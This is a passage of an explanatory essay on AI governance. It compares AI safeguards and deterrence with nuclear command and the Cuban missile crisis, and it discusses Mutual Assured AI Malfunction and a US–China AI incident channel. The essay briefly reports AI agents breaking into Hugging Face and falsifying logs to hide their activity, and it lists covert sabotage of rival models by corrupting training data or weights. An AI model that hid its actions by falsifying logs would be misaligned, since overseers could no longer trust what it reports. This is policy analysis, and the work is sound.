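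### Who profits from wide access

Armies don't sell their warheads, so they lose no sales by locking them up. Gibbons uses the Pentagon's term surety, which means that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. She argues that AI's business model works against surety because companies make money by distributing models quickly and widely. A company with an excellent predictor would lose business if its filter refused a biologist's legitimate questions and a competitor's did not. It could respond by gradually loosening the filter so that the safeguard never gets in the way of the work, the same motive that Blair attributed to Strategic Air Command.

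Users also have good reasons to want access to a predictor. If it could help find treatments for malaria, every locked tier would delay some useful research. The "always" half of the dilemma, ensuring that authorized people can always use the system, is therefore much more valuable for a predictor than for a bomb, at least to people who hope nobody ever uses the bomb.

Governments can also press companies to loosen restrictions. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost a Department of Defense contract because it objected to its models possibly being used for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which courts have found unlawful. A company that locks its predictor against misuse would sometimes have to lock out its own government, which can punish it in ways an ordinary customer can't.

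### Company heads and presidents

Gibbons compares the president's sole authority with the power of the people who run the leading AI companies. She writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but each makes decisions about releasing models that other people might use to do great harm. A former colleague of Altman's said Altman should not be the person with his "finger on the button". In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to be able to stop the release of risky models.

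Gibbons argues that the comparison between the president and company heads fails because they face different checks. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can declare him unfit, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer to investors. She concludes that goodwill isn't enough and that every company needs regulation.

She is right about democratic legitimacy, but the checks she lists are weaker than she suggests when a president orders a launch. Impeachment takes weeks and a launch takes minutes, so only a refusal by the military could stop one in time, and that depends on a few senior officers. A company head who wants to release a model usually needs weeks of testing and preparation, which would give a board, a regulator or a court time to step in. Waiting for outside approval would do much less harm before an AI release than before a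 nuclear launch, so the lack of such a requirement is harder to defend. A company might object that delay helps its rivals, but a rule that applied to all of them would largely remove that problem within one country.

Boards alone are an unreliable check. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back in charge within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return.

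Releasing a predictor is also a closer match to Eisenhower's advance permission to his commanders than to a president's launch order. A president who orders a launch decides how to use the weapons, whereas a company head who releases a predictor lets millions of other people decide how to use it. Eisenhower likewise passed a dangerous choice to people he could not supervise when they made it, but he chose officers he could dismiss and allowed them to act only under narrow conditions. On this view, a company has to decide whom it can safely trust with which functions, and replacing one cautious executive with a committee of them wouldn't settle that.

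Gibbons also argues that surety is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, citing the break-in at Hugging Face as her example. A predictor that works as its designers intend would remove part of that difficulty, because it would have no task of its own and no reason to try to escape. Its owners wouldn't have to guard against the predictor itself, but they would still have to guard it against thieves and dishonest users, as an army guards its warheads.

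Events in 2026 cast doubt on the idea that company heads decide alone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. A government can evidently overrule a company after it releases a model, which no one can do to a president after a launch. Rasser complains that the government lacks options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Even the shutdown worked only because users reached the models through the companies' own computers. If the companies had published the weights, anyone who had already downloaded them could have kept using the models.

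## The Cuban missile crisis: when deterrence holds and when it fails

Locks and codes can't stop a leader who has the authority to launch, so nuclear states also try to deter each other's leaders by threatening to strike back. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 strained deterrence more than any other event of the Cold War. The threat of retaliation restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it had much less effect on some of the people who carried their weapons.

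### Deterrence as a calculation

An attacker holds back when

G < p × C

Deterrence works if G < p × C, where G is what the attacker would gain, C is what he would lose if punished, and p is the chance that somebody identifies him and carries out the punishment. Suppose a government values a neighbour's province at 10 and its own cities at 100. The threat of losing those cities deters it if p exceeds 0.1. Nuclear punishment is so destructive that even a small chance of it can be enough. If the victim could only impose sanctions that would make the attacker lose 20, p would have to exceed 0.5.

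All of these are the attacker's own estimates. A weapon he doesn't know about adds nothing to C, and a victim who intends to retaliate won't deter him if he thinks she is bluffing.

It helps to split p into its parts:

p = (chance of identification) × (chance that the victim dares to retaliate) × (chance that her weapons survive the attack)

With values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, p is 0.36 and deterrence holds comfortably. If the chance of identification drops from 0.9 to 0.2, p falls to 0.08 and deterrence fails, even though the victim is as strong and determined as before.

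Deterrence requires attribution (establishing who carried out an attack), a credible threat, and second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains why large nuclear states have usually had second-strike capability. An attacker doesn't know where all the other side's submarines and mobile launchers are, and can't reliably destroy the silos before the missiles inside them are launched.

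C is large only for someone who wants to survive. The formula also describes a person making a decision, so it is of little use for understanding a state whose officers can fire without asking their leader.

### Missiles ninety miles from Florida

In July 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. Khrushchev wanted to deter an American invasion, after the United States had failed to overthrow Castro at the Bay of Pigs the year before. On 14 October, an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the launch sites. According to the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, the missiles could reach most of the continental United States, and Soviet officials had repeatedly denied installing them.

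Khrushchev insisted that the missiles were defensive. In his letter to Kennedy of 26 October (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962), he compared them to a cannon, which can guard a border or clear the way for an invasion. "Without people, any means however powerful cannot be offensive," he wrote. He was right that a missile's purpose comes from its operator, but Kennedy could not verify that purpose, and it could change overnight.

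All of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Kennedy instead announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba on 22 October. He avoided the word "blockade", which in law assumes a state of war. On television that evening he said he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, so Khrushchev could not have blamed a launch on Castro.

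Credibility was harder to establish. In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, Kennedy (1962) wrote that he had been most concerned that the Soviet government might not correctly understand American will and determination. Words alone could hardly ensure that it did, and as the crisis went on, American forces moved to DEFCON 2, a readiness level that meant war involving Strategic Air Command was imminent.

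The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but Kennedy could not be sure that a first strike would destroy every Soviet weapon. Khrushchev warned him that if the Americans attacked, they would get back at least what they had sent. He also told Kennedy that he wanted to live, and that "only lunatics or suicides" would do what Washington accused him of planning. Most of the conditions for deterrence were therefore in place between the two leaders, but their control over their own forces was less certain.

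### 27 October

In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev suggested that he would have no need to keep Soviet military specialists in Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. In a second message the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. While Kennedy's advisers were working out how to respond, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

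Most historians think Soviet officers on the island gave the order to fire without Khrushchev's approval. *Black Saturday Escapes Catastrophe*, a podcast with the historian Serhii Plokhy, adds that Soviet forces there believed an invasion was imminent. If so, Khrushchev's careful weighing of gains and losses did not influence the most provocative Soviet act of the crisis. Kennedy and his advisers prepared to attack Cuba within days.

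Another U-2 got lost the same day. *Black Saturday*, an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, describes how Captain Charles Maultsby was on a routine flight to collect air samples when the northern lights dazzled him. He strayed over Chukotka, in the far east of the Soviet Union, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. American fighters carrying nuclear-tipped missiles took off as well. Nobody in Washington had ordered a flight over Soviet territory, but a Soviet officer could reasonably have taken Maultsby's flight for a last look at targets before an attack.

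According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), American intelligence also never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December. Some were for tactical weapons, short-range arms that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion. Beloborodov, a Soviet commander, later said that using them would have been "the beginning of the end".

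The Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba could not deter the invasion that the Joint Chiefs recommended, because the Joint Chiefs did not know about them. An American landing force might have come ashore within range of nuclear weapons its commanders had not planned for. If Khrushchev had announced the weapons, an invasion would have looked much more dangerous, but Kennedy's advisers would also have had another reason to strike quickly.

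### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy knew about the submarines but not about the nuclear torpedoes. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how the Navy tried to make the submarines surface by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled that the president was most worried during the minutes when the defence secretary explained this procedure.

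The Americans sent Moscow a description of the signal. The Soviet commanders said in later interviews that they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012), but Peace News, a British magazine that draws on Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, says the message reached B-59 before the submarine dived on 25 October. The description might not have helped much, because practice charges and real ones are hard to tell apart from inside a submarine.

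By 27 October B-59's batteries were almost flat, and most of its compartments were between 45 and 50 °C. The best-known account of what happened next comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He says that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and lost his temper after an especially strong explosion. Savitsky told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he said. Then he controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

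Other accounts place the greatest danger after the submarine surfaced that night. An American aircraft flew low over it with a searchlight on, firing its guns and dropping flares. Savitsky apparently took this for an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalman had got stuck with his equipment in the narrow passage down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that an American destroyer was signalling an apology and called off the preparations.

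It isn't clear how far the order got. The National Security Archive, which interviewed Ryurik Ketov, captain of one of the other submarines, reports that it never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News, citing Plokhy, reports that the crew later closed the torpedo tube doors, which suggests that they had started to carry out the order.

Historians have reason to be careful with these accounts. According to Burr and Blanton, the other submarine commanders did not believe in 2002 that Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov said in 2012 that Savitsky had given it, but Ketov was not on board. Of the men who described the scene on the conning tower, only Arkhipov had been there. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov (1997) said only that the searchlight had blinded the captain, who for a moment could not give any orders. He mentioned neither the nuclear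 torpedo nor his own part. He was also angry that a newspaper had published the story, which he saw as an attempt to defame Soviet commanders, so his omissions are weak evidence against it.

In the popular version, three officers voted on whether to fire, and only Arkhipov voted against. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this version but calls the exact details controversial. Orlov describes a consultation and mentions no vote. The National Security Archive reports that captains had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack punctured the hull. On another of the submarines, B-130, a security officer told the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. These rules are hard to reconcile, and Krepon (2010) notes about the Arkhipov story that oral histories are only as reliable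 as the memories behind them.

Arkhipov probably calmed his captain, Savitsky, at a dangerous moment. Whether he "saved the world", as Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive put it, depends on whether Savitsky would otherwise have fired and whether the United States would have answered with a large nuclear attack. Burr and Blanton expected at least some nuclear response. The Americans would have known that the torpedo was Soviet without knowing that Khrushchev had played no part in firing it.

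The captains of B-59 and B-130 also differed in how they weighed their own survival. Nikolai Shumkov of B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared, apparently to impress the political officer, but told his men he would not use the nuclear one "because we would go up with it if we did". The prospect of dying deterred Shumkov, but Savitsky of B-59, if Orlov remembers correctly, had accepted that he and his crew would die, so a threat of retaliation would not have deterred him at that moment.

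### The settlement and the hotline

On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy replied to the first of Khrushchev's two proposals and publicly ignored the second. He offered to end the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles (Unredacted, *Document Friday*, 2010). Meanwhile, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey, as long as this stayed out of any public agreement. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba. The Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

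After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States sent 15 Jupiter missiles to Turkey to reassure allies that it would still defend them. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* treats this deployment as an important cause of the crisis. Each country had put missiles near the other's border as a deterrent, and each found the other's missiles intolerable.

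Khrushchev feared that if he gave in, he would lose Cuba to an invasion anyway. Kennedy's promise not to invade, which was part of the settlement, made giving in less dangerous, and it may have mattered as much as his threats. The formula leaves this out because it compares attacking with doing nothing and assumes that doing nothing carries no loss.

Messages moved slowly throughout the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow received Khrushchev's letter of 26 October at 4:43 p.m., when it was still morning in Washington, but the White House did not have it until the evening. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between their capitals. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The link carried typed messages by teletype, although people often picture a red telephone (U.S. State Department,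 *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*, 1984). It would have saved hours in exchanging letters, but it would not have helped Savitsky, who could not reach his own headquarters.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Kennedy could not easily threaten to start a nuclear war over the missiles, since the war would have destroyed much of his own country. The economist Thomas Schelling had recently offered a solution to this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" (Schelling, 1980). History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his later illustration of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse. One wants the other to give in. She can't convincingly threaten to jump, because she would die too, but she can move closer to the edge, where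 either of them might slip.

Deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster in this way is called brinkmanship. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each leader would lose 100 in a war, and that removing the missiles is worth 20 to Kennedy while keeping them is worth 10 to Khrushchev. Nobody would believe a threat of certain war, because Kennedy would lose 100 to gain 20. Now suppose he takes a step that brings a 15% risk of war if the missiles stay. The expected loss is 15 for each side. That is more than the missiles are worth to Khrushchev, so he should give in, and less than their removal is worth to Kennedy, so the threat is believable. Any risk between roughly 10% and 20% would work.

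Kennedy would have to guess what the missiles were worth to Khrushchev. If they were worth 25, creating a 15% risk of war would achieve nothing. He would also have to know how large a risk he was creating, and on 27 October he could not have known. He had ordered the quarantine without knowing that the submarines his navy was hunting had nuclear torpedoes. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the crisis as brinkmanship, and their estimates suggest that it came very close to the brink. McDermott adds that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control, and cannot be sure what their opponents are thinking or feeling.

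Brinkmanship therefore makes deterrence depend on risks that neither leader fully controls, which conflicts with the safeguards described earlier. If a president had perfect locks on his weapons, disciplined crews and reliable radios, he could promise that nothing would happen without his order, and his opponent would have less to fear from a long standoff. Some leaders may even gain from appearing to have poor control over their forces.

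The strategy also assumes that wars can start without anyone deciding to start them. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among historians and political scientists, notes that much American thinking about nuclear weapons rests on this idea. It also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning against arguing from lofty abstractions. If wars rarely start without a decision, a threat based on chance is mostly bluff, and the crisis of October 1962 was less dangerous than it looked.

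### Restraint or a narrow escape

Many people regard the outcome as a success for deterrence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis* ranks the American response among the country's best foreign policy decisions, because Kennedy worried about escalation and sought a way out through private channels. In American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002), Khrushchev's son credits both leaders. The record supports these views on the main point. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had the means to attack and advisers or allies who wanted them to be tougher, but both made concessions because they feared a nuclear war.

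Others attribute the outcome to luck. The National Interest's *Exposed*, an article about the submarines, argues that the reasons no nuclear exchange happened were far too circumstantial to rely on. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later doubted that anyone can manage such a crisis.

Both views can be right, because they are about different people. Fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it did not stop Soviet officers from shooting down the U-2, and it may have pushed Savitsky towards firing his torpedo. A defender of brinkmanship could plausibly reply that the incidents both leaders knew about, such as the shooting-down, helped to end the crisis by showing them that they were losing control of events. That argument can't apply to B-59. Kennedy did not know about its torpedo and Savitsky had no contact with Moscow, so the danger added to the risk of war without giving either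 leader a reason to settle.

### Deterring the users of a scientific predictor

Suppose somebody uses a scientific predictor to design a new weapon, perhaps a pathogen, and considers using the weapon. Any threat has to deter the user, because the predictor has nothing to lose. The figures in this table are again invented, and the gain from attacking is 10 in every row.

| Who might attack | p | C | p × C | Deterred? |
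|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that expects others to trace the attack | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| A state whose attack looks like a natural outbreak | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | No |
| A small group that expects to stay unidentified | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | No |
| A known group whose members accept their own death | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | No |

A government is the easiest of these to deter because it has territory, cities and leaders who usually want to keep their jobs and their lives. Governments might also deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. But a predictor could weaken deterrence between states by speeding up military research. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could make weapons about ten times cheaper to develop and build, and that a country with a large lead could then hope to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a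 first strike. This is speculative, and submarines may remain hard to find, but such a strike would remove the rival's second-strike capability, on which nuclear deterrence depends.

Harsher penalties do little to deter a group that expects to stay hidden. If the chance of being caught, p, is 0.02, the penalty, C, would have to exceed 500 to outweigh a gain of 10, and someone who already faces death or life in prison has little more to lose. Better detection would help more. A company's records of who asked its predictor what could help investigators, but not if the group used a stolen or published copy. The group could also ask its copy which method investigators would be least likely to trace. Investigators could use a predictor too, and it is unclear which side would gain more.

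A government could try Kennedy's approach and hold another state responsible for whatever comes from its territory. That was reasonable when the Soviet Union owned the missiles in Cuba and its own troops guarded them. It makes much less sense if the attacker is a handful of people with a downloaded AI model, because their government may not know they exist and so may be unable to stop them.

A high chance of being caught does little to deter people who are willing to die. Khrushchev could treat lunatics and suicides as a figure of speech because he was writing to another head of government, and very few heads of government fit that description. If millions of people can use a capable predictor, some of them may fit it. A government can't deter these people with threats of punishment, so it has to keep the predictor out of their hands or make sure that an attack would fail.

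## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence applied to AI

A state that fears a rival's AI could threaten to wreck it before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when the paper came out. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and they suggest ways to keep the standoff stable.

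### Why a rival's AI project looks like a threat

A government that wants its state to survive has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the AI, every country may be in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

The fear of domination comes from weapons that AI might help to invent. Some, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, would leave nuclear deterrence in place, but others would remove it, for instance by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are or by shooting down nearly every incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting position a strategic monopoly.

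They also think the lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research without people. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, raised this fear again in a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times smarter than people.

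Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. These cases show that leaders take such threats seriously, but also suggest that they may accept a dangerous rival rather than go to war to stop it.

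### From espionage to missiles

The paper describes a ladder of increasingly drastic responses:

1. Espionage: spies read a developer's internal messages and learn where its project is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks: hackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
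4. Physical attacks: missiles or bombs hit the data centre or its power plant.
5. Wider conflict: the state attacks many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states probably wouldn't need physical attacks. They also doubt that a developer could protect itself by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Engineers would struggle to cool the computers or add more later. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

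To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that each side know what the other would do at each step. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and keeping AI chips away from smugglers. It suggests agreements not to fortify data centres, following the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

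### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the state threatens | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project |
| When it acts | After an attack | Before the rival can use the AI |
| What sets it off | Missiles or nuclear explosions | A judgment that a project has become too dangerous |
| What has to survive | Missiles and submarines | Spies, hacking tools and missiles |

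The difference in timing makes MAIM's threat easier to believe than MAD's. A leader whose cities are already in ruins gains little by destroying the enemy's, so an attacker may hope that she won't retaliate. Sabotage, by contrast, would remove the danger that prompted it. But this also gives a state a reason to sabotage a rival without waiting to see whether deterrence works, which makes MAIM closer to preventive war than MAD is.

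A state that loses its own AI project can still sabotage its rival's, because its spies and missiles don't depend on that project. In this respect, its ability to respond survives a first strike. But it might lose that ability if the rival builds a superintelligent AI, which could perhaps find the spies and block the hackers. So unlike nuclear retaliation, which can wait until after an attack, sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds.

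MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that concealment makes it less stable, because nobody can sabotage an AI project they can't find. Hidden submarines make nuclear deterrence more stable because a first strike can't destroy them.

### How certain sabotage has to be

Losing an AI project is much less terrible than suffering a nuclear attack, so sabotage has to be more certain if it is to deter anyone. Let V be what a state would gain from AI dominance, K what it would lose if a rival stopped it, and s the chance that the rival does so in time. The state holds back if its expected loss exceeds its expected gain:

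s × K > (1 − s) × V, or s > V / (V + K)

Suppose dominance is worth 100. The other numbers here are invented too.

| What the state would lose | K | Chance of sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI project | 20 | more than 83% |
| The project and other valuable assets | 100 | more than 50% |
| The project and its cities | 1,000 | more than 9% |

A rival can therefore make up for uncertain sabotage by threatening more than the AI project, so the most severe threats matter even if nobody wants to carry them out. But a threat to destroy cities over a computer program is hard to believe.

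Hiding several projects makes sabotage less certain. Suppose a state splits the same budget among five secret projects, any of which could succeed, and its rival has a 90% chance of stopping each one. If these chances are independent, the rival has a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance of stopping all five, well below the 83% it needs in the first row.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that nobody can build superintelligence in five small, hidden places, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips in large data centres, which satellites can easily spot. This is a good answer as long as training needs that much hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that AI development may one day need fewer chips and less centralisation, and hope that inspections could then take over.

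### A trigger that nobody can see

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Refining MAIM*, a critique about what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence. One condition is that both sides can recognise what would provoke a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the critique.

An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, explains why a breakthrough in AI would be hard to detect. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials did not believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence would probably leave no evidence this definite, and people might take a long time to agree that it had arrived. The article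 notes that the progress of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek surprised Americans, as Sputnik had in 1957.

Even inspectors with access to a data centre might disagree about what they had found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement shows in advance what harm an AI could do, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are too immature to convince every expert.

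*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might inspect a developer's code and report only whether the site was building a dangerous model, without revealing trade secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative. They also write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That might make every developer cautious, but a developer can't reliably avoid an attack if it can't predict what its rivals will believe.

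Discovering a rival's project late is more dangerous when research moves faster. If automated research ran ten times faster than today's, a project would advance by two and a half years' worth of work at today's pace in the three months a rival needed to discover it and agree on a response. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act well before a project is complete. But a state that acts earlier will have weaker evidence and will attack more harmless projects by mistake.

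States may have less reason to hurry than this suggests. The Modern War Institute cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. The first state to build a powerful AI might therefore need a long time to turn it into military power, and its rivals could watch what it built.

### Sabotage that delays or escalates

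Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what its engineers know. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, but Iran continued enriching. A state that wanted superintelligence badly enough could rebuild and hide the next project better.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept that sabotage only delays AI development. They expect a standoff that postpones superintelligence, but they don't want it to last for decades. During the standoff, states that wanted the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections. Whether the delay is worth the danger depends on how governments use the time, and an attack could just as easily make them less willing to negotiate.

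A missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear warnings and better cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles. They note that training runs fail unpredictably even without interference, which would give a saboteur cover. But covert sabotage conflicts with their advice that each side's readiness to attack should be common knowledge. A developer who mistakes sabotage for a bug loses time but is not deterred. Mistaking a bug for sabotage could be worse. American officers could check the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 against their sensors, but a government whose most important training run had failed might have no independent way to rule out an attack.

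Another proposal would use deterrence to protect AI projects. Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that states threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully. If this threat and the threat of sabotage were both credible, a state would fear building a dominant AI and its rival would fear sabotaging it. Governments would then have to guess which fear was stronger, much as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba.

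These threats may have to restrain company leaders rather than heads of government. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and may give too little weight to national interests. A threat against the United States would restrain an American company only if the government acted on it, for example by ordering the company to stop.

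It is hard to test whether MAIM already works. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Freedman and Michaels as saying that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". Years without an attack on a data centre would fit the theory, but they could also mean that governments didn't yet find any project frightening enough to attack.

### Whether an AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence

Much of the case for sabotage depends on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind in AI. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a March 2026 interview, concludes that they probably would. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that as long as a weaker state can retaliate with nuclear weapons, even a rival with a large technological lead has to restrain itself. If AI removed that ability, the leading state could coerce everyone else. A state therefore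 has much more reason to attack a rival's data centre if it expects to lose its nuclear-armed submarines than if it trusts them to survive.

Govind Pimpale, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation essay mentioned earlier, is less reassuring. His longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that after gaining a sufficient AI lead, a country would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Smaller warheads might make a leader more willing to consider a strike, though they wouldn't make it easier to carry out.

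The weaker state could respond with treaties, alliances, more warheads or a higher state of alert. Pimpale thinks the leading state could adapt faster to each. A higher state of alert would also bring back the danger of false alarms like those of the Cold War.

But the weaker state can use AI too. The Modern War Institute argues that AI could help hide nuclear forces as much as find them. Underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and false images could mislead the enemy's satellites. An attacker also has to find nearly every submarine, because one that escapes could destroy many cities. The more optimistic view is therefore more convincing for states with large and varied forces than for a country with a few missiles and no submarines.

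Pimpale's estimate also weakens the case for early sabotage. If the leader needed years to build new weapons after it had the AI, its rivals could watch for factories, sensors and missiles, which are easier to recognise than a dangerous set of weights. Some preparations might stay secret, but a visible military build-up would be a much better reason for sabotage than a guess about a training run.

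### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have taken a more modest step. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He left chip export restrictions out of the proposal. Five days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Beijing confirmed both. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House described the dialogue as being about "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement used the usual term.

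The governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would likely count. He adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants the two leaders to hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

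Such a channel could prevent some misunderstandings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that found similar agents in its power grid might suspect a foreign attack, and a prompt warning from the other side would give it another explanation. It would still have to decide whether to believe the warning. The 1963 hotline had the same limit, since a government could use it to send a denial but not to prove that the denial was true.

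Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

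Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

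The published wording on the channel covers incidents and contains no agreement about which AI projects would provoke sabotage, so the two governments have not yet set the clear limits that MAIM needs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved about as much as the relationship allows, partly because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

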